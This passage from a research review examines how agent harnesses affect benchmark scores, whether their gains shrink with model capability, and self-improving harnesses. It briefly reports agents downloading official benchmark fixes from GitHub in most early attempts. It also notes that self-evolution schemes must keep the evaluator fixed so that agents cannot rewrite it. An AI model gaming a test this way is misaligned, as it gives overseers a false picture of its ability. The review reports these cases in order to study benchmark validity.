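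Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't measurably change its success rate. Resources beyond that helped it solve tasks. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages, and under strict limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any solution code. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test conditions match.

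The service that runs the model also affects the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, found providers that returned empty responses, cut answers short or rejected requests when busy. Provider errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4, and *Finding the Right Fit* scored them as failures. A harness that recovers from such errors deserves some credit, but the size of its lead then depends on how reliable the provider was during the test.

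### Epoch AI's results on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. It concludes that the harness affects scores more than any other choice in the test setup. These are maximum differences, so they are consistent with Liu and Han's finding that most gaps between current harnesses are within 5 points.

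Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a further change in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Because all three changed together, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the harness. Scores for the same model from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable, and Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older ones.

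The page also marks the benchmark as "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that contamination, meaning test material in the training data, increasingly distorts the scores. A model that has memorized a fix has less need of tools to find it, so contamination could hide the value of a good harness. Web access can also distort the comparison. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so a harness with better web tools might have scored higher just by making the fix easier to find. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked network access, as Epoch does.

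### Where the sixfold claim comes from

Lee and colleagues state that changing the harness around a fixed model can produce a sixfold performance gap. They cite *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the 50-task mobile programming test described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks in Cursor and one in OpenCode. The tasks come from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network.

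The tests inspected the text of each proposed change for signs of the required edits, such as a new setting or a change in the right file, but didn't run the agents' code. A change that passed might therefore not work in the app.

The difference could also be due to chance. At least five tasks must have been solved in Cursor but not in OpenCode. If chance alone decided which harness succeeded on each of these five, all would favour the same harness one time in 16. The gap is smaller when measured by individual checks, of which 28.1% passed in Cursor and 12.0% in OpenCode, a ratio of 2.3.

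Other models in the same test had very different ratios. GLM-4.6 scored 12% in Codex and 8% in OpenCode, a ratio of 1.5. GPT-5.1 scored highest in the open-source harness, with 6% in OpenCode, 2% in Cursor and 0% in Codex, so its ratio is infinite. When scores are this close to zero, a difference of one or two tasks can change the ratio greatly.

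## Does the harness matter less as models get stronger?

The same harness can help one model a great deal and another hardly at all. If the difference depends on how capable the model is, work on harnesses will become either less or more valuable as models improve. The effect hasn't vanished yet. *How good is your harness?* finds that picking the best harness improves results on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 about as much as picking the best model.

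### Two predictions

The argument that harnesses help less as models get stronger draws on Sutton (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton gives the example of chess, where most researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the methods that defeated the world champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. A harness that prescribes a search procedure or divides the work into fixed roles builds in its developers' knowledge of how to do the task. By analogy, a stronger model should be able to work that out for itself.

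This argument doesn't apply to every part of a harness. A shell and a rule that runs the agent 100 times both contain little human knowledge about any particular task. Both let the agent use more computation, so they are closer to the general methods Sutton favours.

The opposite prediction is that the harness will matter more as models get stronger, because only strong models can make good use of a complex one. Subagents help only if the main model can write clear assignments and use the reports, and a memory tool helps only if the model takes useful notes. Adding these features to a weak model's harness may just give it more ways to fail.

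Both predictions can be true of the same component, since its benefit could grow as models learn to use it and then shrink once they no longer need it.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether gains shrink also depends on how researchers measure them. An agent whose success rate rises from 50% to 60% gains ten percentage points, and one that rises from 90% to 94% gains four. But the second agent cuts its failures by 40%, compared with 20% for the first.

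Log-odds take this into account. For a success rate $p$, they are

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Going from 50% to 60% raises the log-odds by 0.41, from 0 to 0.41. Going from 90% to 94% raises them by 0.55, from 2.20 to 2.75, even though the gain is only 4 percentage points instead of 10.

A harness can seem to matter less as models improve even if its effect on the odds of success stays the same. For example, a harness that always multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise a 10% success rate by about 4 percentage points, a 50% rate by 10 and a 90% rate by about 3.

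Percentage points are the right measure of how many more tasks an agent will complete. Log-odds are better for judging whether a stronger model needs a harness less, because they partly correct for the limited room for scores to change near 0% and 100%.

### Shrinking gains in bug repair

Hu and colleagues compared published leaderboard results for SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how much higher three harnesses scored than mini-SWE-agent with the same model, first in points and then in log-odds calculated from the scores. The leaderboard lists one of the harnesses only as "Tools".

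| Harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | +13.60 (0.57) | +5.47 (0.25) | – |
| SWE-agent | +9.60 (0.39) | +4.07 (0.18) | – |
| Tools | +10.40 (0.43) | +7.47 (0.35) | +5.60 (0.27) |

The leads shrink in both percentage points and odds ratios, so the smaller room for improvement at high success rates can't explain the decline. If OpenHands had multiplied Claude 4 Sonnet's odds of success by the same factor as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, its lead would have been nearly 12 percentage points.

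The minimal harness caught up because the newer model did much better in it. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.80% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64.93% with Claude 4 Sonnet. That 12-point gain is almost as large as the one OpenHands had added to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. However, the comparison covers only two or three models from one company, and the leaderboard entries may not all use the same version of each harness.

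Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-repair benchmark that covers several programming languages. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.00 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. If changing the harness flips 13% of outcomes, as Liu and Han found on their hardest tasks, this drop is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

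Among the DeepSeek models, the gain from using OpenCode rose and then fell as the models got stronger. OpenCode made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate models more, and led by only 0.6 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). If OpenCode multiplied every model's odds of success by the same factor, the gain in points could also rise and then fall this way, but only if the strongest model scored close to 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 34%, so a constant effect on the odds doesn't explain its small gain.

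The trajectories suggest why. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only nine steps in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, so it hardly used the larger set of tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made more than two tool calls per step in OpenCode and finished in about half as many steps as in mini-SWE-agent. It could clearly operate the complex harness, but it could fix nearly as many bugs without it.

### Larger gains on unfamiliar work

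The results were different on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require an agent to work out how to use an existing code repository for a practical job. The gains there began with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

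Comparing the same two models on different work shows how much the task matters. The table gives OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent, in points, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +2.67 | +8.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.6 | +7.34 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores in mini-SWE-agent are far from 0% and 100% on both benchmarks, so the difference in gains comes from the work itself.

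Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons. A bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions in a few files, while rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Model developers have also focused on bug repair for years, so the models may have learned the routine in training. If training is the main reason, the gains on ProgramBench could fade too once developers train models on similar tasks.

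It is harder to interpret why weaker models didn't gain. They may be unable to use OpenCode's features, or too weak to get far on these tasks in any harness. Hu and colleagues also turned off reasoning mode for every model, which could make a harness's planning tools more useful than they normally would be.

### Machine-learning engineering

Harnesses have become especially elaborate in machine-learning engineering, where an agent builds, trains and tests a prediction model and keeps improving it for hours. Developers have added search trees, populations of competing programs and teams of specialised agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tests whether these additions still help. It uses MLE-bench, a set of tasks from public Kaggle competitions, so an agent's results can be compared with those of human entrants.

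They started with a plain chat setup. The model writes a complete script in one reply, the harness runs it, and if the script fails, the model sees only the error message. They then gave the model a shell and access to files so that it could inspect the data and debug its own code, which produced by far the largest improvement they measured. It helped even the comparatively weak Gemma 4, but the frontier models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved dramatically, and the finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more than their preview versions. For this component, the evidence favours the prediction that better models gain more from a harness.

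The other additions made little difference. Brilliantov and colleagues chained sessions for 24 hours under four search rules, such as always continuing from the best solution so far. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 6.60. A single 24-hour session, which they call Malena, won medals significantly more often than any of the search rules. Malena's harness lets the model submit results, check the remaining time and run jobs in the background, and it prompts the model to continue whenever it stops.

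Adding more agents to Malena didn't help. The table shows the share of 14 competitions in which GLM 5.2 won a medal.

| Setup | Medal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 48.2–62.9% |
| With subagents | 45.2% | 38.1–54.8% |
| Three parallel sessions | 52.4% | 42.8–61.9% |
| Three parallel sessions that exchange messages | 33.3% | 23.8–40.5% |

The parallel sessions shared one machine, so competition for its graphics card may have held them back.

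Brilliantov and colleagues also compared Malena with four published harnesses, giving each the same model, hardware and time. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. None of the four was significantly better than Malena with any frontier model. Malena trailed only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, where a tree-search harness called MLEvolve had a higher average, though the intervals overlapped. The study is therefore good evidence that strong models don't need the extra structure, but only slight evidence that weaker ones do.

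In the trajectories, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 themselves carried out much of the search that older harnesses prescribe. Each built one general pipeline and spent the rest of the run adjusting it, reusing code and partly trained models from earlier attempts. Towards the end they shifted to combining several models, a standard way to gain the last few points in a competition.

The result has some limits. Brilliantov and colleagues developed Malena and may have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses, although they did fix bugs in those. MLE-bench consists of public competitions that may appear in the models' training data. On NatureBench, a newer set of research tasks, Malena scored about the same as the published harness AiScientist when both used Kimi K3 (26.7% and 27.1%).

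Malena, the minimal harness here, also runs on OpenCode, which Hu and colleagues treat as the complex harness. This removes most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Both are consistent with the view that strong models benefit from a good set of general tools but gain little from adding a prescribed procedure.

### Do strong models need their own harness?

If strong models depend less on the harness, their performance should also drop less in an unfamiliar one. Ramp, a business software company, ran models in their native harnesses and in a generic harness with only a shell. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares each model's performance drop in the generic harness with its score on a general intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows the three largest drops and the three smallest.

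| Model | Index score | Native harness | Generic harness | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across all 13 models, higher scores on the index went with smaller losses ($R^2 = 0.304$, $p = 0.051$). This evidence is suggestive but weak. The correlation is 0.55, and with so few models its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.85. The p-value is also too low, because micjm noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart and then tested it on the same data.

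GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8, so something other than general capability must also matter, such as how closely a developer trained the model around its own harness. METR's earlier comparison found no clear advantage for two native harnesses, but it doesn't settle the question either.

### A preregistered test on general-assistant tasks

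The most direct test of the shrinking-gains prediction appears to contradict it. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published his predictions before collecting any data. One was that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness. He ran five models on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions from GAIA, with three attempts per question, in three harnesses:

- ReAct, the ordinary loop.
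- A team of three roles played by the same model. A planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back.
- A planner that writes one plan without using any tools, followed by an executor that carries it out.

| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner, actor and rater, Level 2 | Planner, then executor, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 2 | Largest gap, Level 1 |
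|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

The gap between harnesses shrinks from Haiku to Opus on the easier questions, as Starace predicted, but Opus has the largest gap on the harder ones. In a statistical test on the log-odds scale that combined both difficulty levels, harness effects differed between models but did not shrink with capability. Starace suggests that a poor harness may waste more of a strong model's ability when the questions are hard, or that Opus may score too high on the easier questions for a difference to show.

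The 28-point gap is hard to interpret because a software defect cut short some of the Claude models' attempts, mostly in the two harnesses with planners, and the table leaves those attempts out. Counting them as failures reduces Opus's gap to 14 points, but neither figure is quite right. The defect occurred after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the prompt, so it probably affected long attempts at difficult questions. Leaving those out would make the planner harnesses look better than they were.

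The tools also differed. ReAct agents had a web browser, while agents in the other two harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. Opus's gain could therefore come from better search rather than from planning.

The two planner harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them gives a cleaner test. On the harder questions, their scores differed by 26 points with Haiku, about 3 with Sonnet and 1 with Opus. Within the Claude family, more capable models were therefore less sensitive to the harness's structure. Gemini is an exception, with a gap of 11 points in favour of the planner and executor. Relative to Haiku's gap, Gemini's is larger in log-odds (0.71 compared with 1.15) than in percentage points.

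Haiku's results also show that more structure doesn't necessarily help a weak model. On the easier questions, it scored 46% in ReAct and 23% with the planner and executor. This is likely because nothing checks the executor's answer, so a bad plan leads straight to a wrong result, whereas the rater can send an answer back.

### Very small models

Harnesses can have very large effects on models small enough to run on a home computer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights in five harnesses. In 18 tasks, the models had to produce files such as reports or cleaned data, and a program scored each result from 0 to 1. Wang and Huang built one of the harnesses, Mingbird, which had the highest average score at every model size.

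The study used four measures of how the harness effect changed with model size. The slope is the change in the effect for a tenfold increase in size.

| Measure | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B | 4.7B | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best harness minus worst | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.78 | +0.20 (−0.08 to 0.48) |
| The same without mini-SWE-agent | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.32 | +0.01 (−0.30 to 0.26) |
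| Mingbird minus Goose | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.20 (−0.49 to 0.10) |
| Mingbird minus its best rival | 0.46 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.07 | −0.59 (−0.84 to −0.25) |

The harness effect can thus appear to grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on the measure. The gap between the best and worst harness grew because Mini-SWE-agent scored close to zero with the smallest models and only 0.15 with the largest, while the other harnesses improved. Mini-SWE-agent ends a run if the model keeps replying in the wrong format, which the small Qwen models usually did. At 4.7 billion weights, Mingbird and Goose both got full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks, which limits how far apart their scores can be. The jump at 3.7 billion may reflect the model family, since that model was from the Granite family and the others were Qwen models.

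Wang and Huang conclude that their data can't show whether the harness matters more or less as models get stronger. A valid test would need harnesses that all work at every model size, tasks that the largest model can't already solve, and at least two model families at each size.

The decline in the last row is real but smaller than it looks. It comes mostly from the rising score of the minimal harness Pi, which went from 0.17 with the smallest model to 0.89 with the largest, while Mingbird went from 0.66 to 0.97. Mingbird's lead over Pi therefore fell by 85% in points but by only about 43% in log-odds.

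A small model can need its harness to stop it from repeating a failed command. In Pi, the smallest model tried to list a directory with a badly formed command and sent 274 listing commands, 273 of them identical, until the error messages had filled its context window. In Mingbird, the same model scored 0.79 on the same task because the harness blocked a repeated call and shortened the history. When Wang and Huang switched off a rule that blocks repeated calls, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. Results for this model vary a lot between runs, but on eight tasks it produced files only with the rule on, and there were no tasks on which it produced files only with the rule off.

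### Which components keep their value?

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a harness in which several agents work on a proof like a research group. Its workers used GPT-5.5, and each spent about ten minutes on a small lemma. A verifier with no memory of how the worker found the proof then checked it, and the harness added accepted results to a graph of their dependencies. When a new model came out, the team of mathematicians and AI researchers behind Danus found that the harness held stronger models back.

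Pharos is a rebuilt version of Danus for GPT-6 Astra. It no longer consults a separate expert model, and its workers spend one to two hours on a harder result. It keeps the graph and the independent verifier, and adds a board that tracks possible routes to a proof, so each worker gets only the instructions for its own route. Danus may still be the better choice for weaker models.

Pharos still helped a very strong model. In 20 hours, GPT-6 Astra running in Pharos found a new algebraic proof of a result that implies the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry. The same model had failed in the ordinary chat interface, even with expert guidance. This is one case selected by the system's developers. Pharos also ran seven workers in parallel, so part of the benefit probably came from extra computation.

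Liu distinguishes components that compensate for a model's weaknesses from those that organise the work or manage context, and the evidence broadly supports this distinction. Rules that break loops, step-by-step instructions and fixed search procedures become less useful as models learn to avoid the mistake or plan the work themselves, and they can become a burden if developers leave them in. A shell gives a model something it can't supply itself, and models that are better at using tools benefit more from it. Independent checks and careful control of context should also stay useful for longer, especially on tasks too long for one context window.

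How fast a harness's gains shrink as models improve depends as much on the kind of task as on the component. Gains shrink fastest on tasks with a familiar routine that developers have trained models on, such as bug repair. They last longest on lengthy, open-ended tasks such as rebuilding a program, where a complex harness only helps once the model is fairly strong.

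## Can an agent improve its own harness?

A harness that suits one model may hold back the next, as work on Danus showed, so engineers have to keep rebuilding it. A model can do much of this work itself, because a harness consists of text and code. Some agents have improved a minimal harness until they performed about as well as Codex or Claude Code on tasks they had not practised on. But much of this success comes from fixing basic faults, and on one familiar benchmark the improved harness brought no gain on new tasks.

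### The improvement loop

Most systems repeat the same steps:

1. Run a frozen model in the current harness on a set of practice tasks.
2. Collect the trajectories and grades.
3. Diagnose the failures, looking for problems that recur across tasks.
4. Propose edits to the harness's instructions or code.
5. Test each edited harness, preferably on tasks whose trajectories the proposing model has not seen.
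6. Accept the edits that meet a fixed rule and reject the rest.
7. Return to step 1 with the new harness until the budget runs out, then measure the final version on held-out tasks.

When an agent improves its own harness, the model's weights and the evaluator that grades the runs stay fixed. Almost everything else may change, including tools, memory, compaction and stopping rules. Wei and colleagues' definition of harness self-evolution requires a fixed evaluator. The agent may rewrite checks inside its harness, such as a reviewer that reads a patch before submission, but not the evaluator itself.

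Diagnosing failures is difficult because some come from the model, and no harness edit will fix those. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, suggest comparing what the model worked out with what happened. If the model identified the right fix but the edit tool rejected the patch, the harness is at fault. If every tool call worked but every attempt still got the substance wrong, the search should not change the harness.

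In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model improve the harness it was running in. Their system groups failed runs together only if they match in what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and which general habit lay behind that behaviour. Two runs can both end without the required file yet need different repairs, for example if one agent never wrote the file and the other deleted it. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures.

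The system tests every edit on two sets of tasks. The model sees trajectories from the first set but not from the second. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the system accepts an edit only when

$$\Delta_1 \geq 0,\quad \Delta_2 \geq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) > 0.$$

MiniMax M2.5, for instance, often explored for so long that it never produced the required file. One accepted edit changed its opening instruction to require a first version of the file as early as possible. Another added a warning after 50 tool calls to stop repeating a failed approach and take the smallest remaining step.

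### From designing agents to editing oneself

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) had a model write new agents as programs, drawing on an archive of earlier designs. The model was separate from the agents it designed and did not change itself.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent edits its own code and keeps an archive of the variants. A new variant can branch from any of them, not only the current best. This helps because an early design choice can block later improvements along a single line of edits. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. Shah and Kathrotia report that systems of this kind invented better editing tools and a review step for proposed changes.

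Live-SWE-agent improves its own harness while it works on a problem. It starts with only a shell and writes new tools as it goes, so it needs no separate practice phase.

Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026, returned to using a separate designer but gave it far more evidence. The designer, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can search files containing the code, scores and trajectories of every earlier candidate. One evaluation can produce 10 million tokens of records, so the designer opens only the files it needs, a median of 82 per round in the most demanding test. In a text-classification experiment, the best harness reached 56.7% accuracy when the designer had full records, 41.3% when it had only code and scores, and 38.7% when it had code, scores and summaries. The summaries apparently left out the details that explain a failure.

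Self-Harness followed in June 2026 and did not use the stronger outside model. Hyperagents makes the improvement procedure itself editable, so the system can also change how it looks for improvements. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) makes part of that procedure editable. The model edits its harness while running in it, so a better method of shortening long outputs also helps it read the next batch of trajectories. The outer loop that hands out tasks and runs basic checks stays fixed.

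### Gains on new tasks

Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness most thoroughly on text classification, with GPT-OSS-120B as the frozen model. After 20 rounds and 40 candidates, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on held-out examples, compared with 40.9% for the playbook system ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as ACE did. On nine datasets that the search had not used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% for the model without examples. Some of what the search found therefore applies to classification in general, but the advantage over ACE shrank from 7.7 points to 2.9.

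Meta-Harness started from strong existing harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, and its search used the same tasks as the final test. One of these harnesses, Terminus-KIRA, already scored 74.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, so Meta-Harness's final score of 76.4% is an improvement of only one or two tasks.

Self-Harness started from a minimal harness and had more room to improve. The table shows success rates before and after the search on tasks whose trajectories the model never saw. The number of tasks is in brackets, and each task ran twice.

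| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21) | SWE-bench Verified (33) | AppWorld (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts, small enough to be chance, but its gain on AppWorld is far too large to be luck. The acceptance rule used by Zhang and colleagues rejects any edit that lowers the score on either set of tasks. This makes it likely that the final harnesses would improve on both sets, as all nine did, a result the paper stresses. The model never saw the second set, but scores on it helped decide which edits were kept. The second set is therefore a validation set, and the true gains on new tasks are probably somewhat smaller.

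### Why reported gains can be too large

A search that tests many harnesses and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick one that was lucky. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a limit on the size of this effect, which they call selection optimism. Suppose harness $k$ has a true average score $\mu_k$ and a measured score $X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$, where the noise $\varepsilon_k$ averages zero. If the search tests $K$ harnesses and keeps the one with the highest measured score, $k^*$, then

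$$\mathbb{E}[X_{k^*} - \mu_{k^*}] \leq s\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

Here $s$ describes the size of the noise and equals its standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. The winner's overestimate is the noise in its score, which can't be larger than the largest of the $K$ noise terms. The expected size of that largest term grows only slowly with $K$.

On DeepPlanning, a travel-planning benchmark scored from 0 to 1, single runs of the same agent had a standard deviation of 0.023. With 26 candidates, the limit is

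$$0.023 \times \sqrt{2\ln 26} \approx 0.023 \times 2.55 \approx 0.059.$$

A search could thus show a gain of almost six points, the upper limit, without finding a better harness. If the noise were normally distributed and all 26 harnesses were equally good, the average overestimate would be about 4.6 points.

Averaging four runs per candidate halves $s$ and lowers the limit to 0.029. Tian and colleagues did this when they improved a harness for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, and they also measured each accepted harness again before starting the next round. On 72 tasks that the search never used, the score rose from 0.164 to 0.297, so luck can't explain the gain. (The search did stall eventually, leaving a kind of failure that they then tackled by training.)

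Repeated runs don't help when a harness is overfitted to the practice tasks. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an unrestricted search scored highest on its practice tasks but improved almost nothing on other benchmarks, and more than doubled the tokens used per task.

The remedy is to test on new tasks, but a strict guarantee needs a great many of them. Wei and colleagues derive a rule for accepting edits with at most a probability $\delta$ of ever accepting a harmful one. With $C$ comparisons over the whole search and $m$ fresh tasks in each round, an edit must beat the current harness by more than

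$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(C/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With 26 comparisons, $\delta = 5\%$ and 100 tasks per round, the required lead is 35 points. To accept a 10-point improvement, the search would need about 1,250 new tasks per round. The rule assumes the scores vary as much as possible, so ordinary statistical tests need fewer tasks, but the 21 tasks in the smallest Self-Harness test are still very few.

A weak starting point can also make a search for better harnesses look good. Xu's 49-line starting harness passed the full output of every command to the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching a large document collection, one broad search could print tens of millions of characters and end the run. GPT-5.6 Sol added a limit on output length, and its score rose from 34% to 90%. That one gain accounts for most of its 12.5-point average gain on five benchmarks that it had not practised on. On the other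 four, it gained only 1.6 points on average, which could be chance. The improvement is real, but any finished product already has such a limit.

### More editing or more attempts?

Improving a harness involves running every practice task many times, and extra attempts raise scores even if the harness stays the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave every method five runs per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks, and averaged results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

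| Use of the five runs | Success without test feedback | Solved at least once, with test feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One run only, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Editing one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Editing a separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without test feedback, the model had to choose among its own independent attempts, but this still worked better than editing the harness. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after five rounds of editing a shared harness, probably because it couldn't reliably tell which edits helped. With feedback, both kinds of harness editing did worse than repeatedly revising the solution.

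This comparison leaves out the main advantage of a better harness, which is that developers can search for it once and use it on every later task. To test for this benefit, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose among the candidates on 10 more and measured the winner on the remaining 34. Average success was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

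With 34 tasks, a small improvement could go unnoticed, but one as large as the Terminal-Bench gains in Self-Harness should have shown up. Different starting points may explain part of the contrast. The Self-Harness models solved only 24% to 43% of their unseen tasks at first, so a harness had more basic mistakes to prevent. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks these models can solve.

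Harness editing did much better in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games in a fixed harness. It reached 59.3 when it could edit its memory during play, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. Both models had a limit of 2,000 actions in every setup. They wrote programs, including one that compares two frames of the game, so they didn't have to spot every change themselves.

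In these games, the agent adapts its harness to one game while playing it, much as Live-SWE-agent writes tools for a single bug. This is strong evidence that a model can build useful tools for an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't show that the edited harness would improve play in other games.

### How well do current models do this work?

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve a minimal harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, with 160 tasks for practice. The final score came from 448 separate tasks. The last row of the table covers three harnesses made by people, one for each kind of work.

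| Harness by | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting point) | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| People | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best models nearly matched the human-made harnesses, but most of the gain came in search, where the starting harness had only a shell and a way to submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and clean up pages. On general tasks, its harness beat the human-made one by only two tasks out of 64, and scores on office work barely improved. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks whose scores didn't rise with the quality of the harness, so the gains would be smaller on an ordinary mix of work.

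Many models found their best harness early and made it worse in later rounds. One search with GPT-5.6 Sol cost over $500, while GLM-5.2 reached 43.5 for less than $40.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, focused on cases in which every test is expensive and noisy. The optimising model can run the practice and validation tasks only about four times each, so it has to choose carefully which edits to test. Its result is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves on hidden tasks,

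$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}.$$

A harness that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%, so $g = 0.5$. When all the models worked through OpenCode, Claude Opus 5 achieved a $g$ of 0.63 on OfficeQA, 0.48 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.29 on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Terra achieved 0.14, 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. On average, the choice of optimising model mattered more than the coding harness it worked through, and native harnesses had no consistent advantage.

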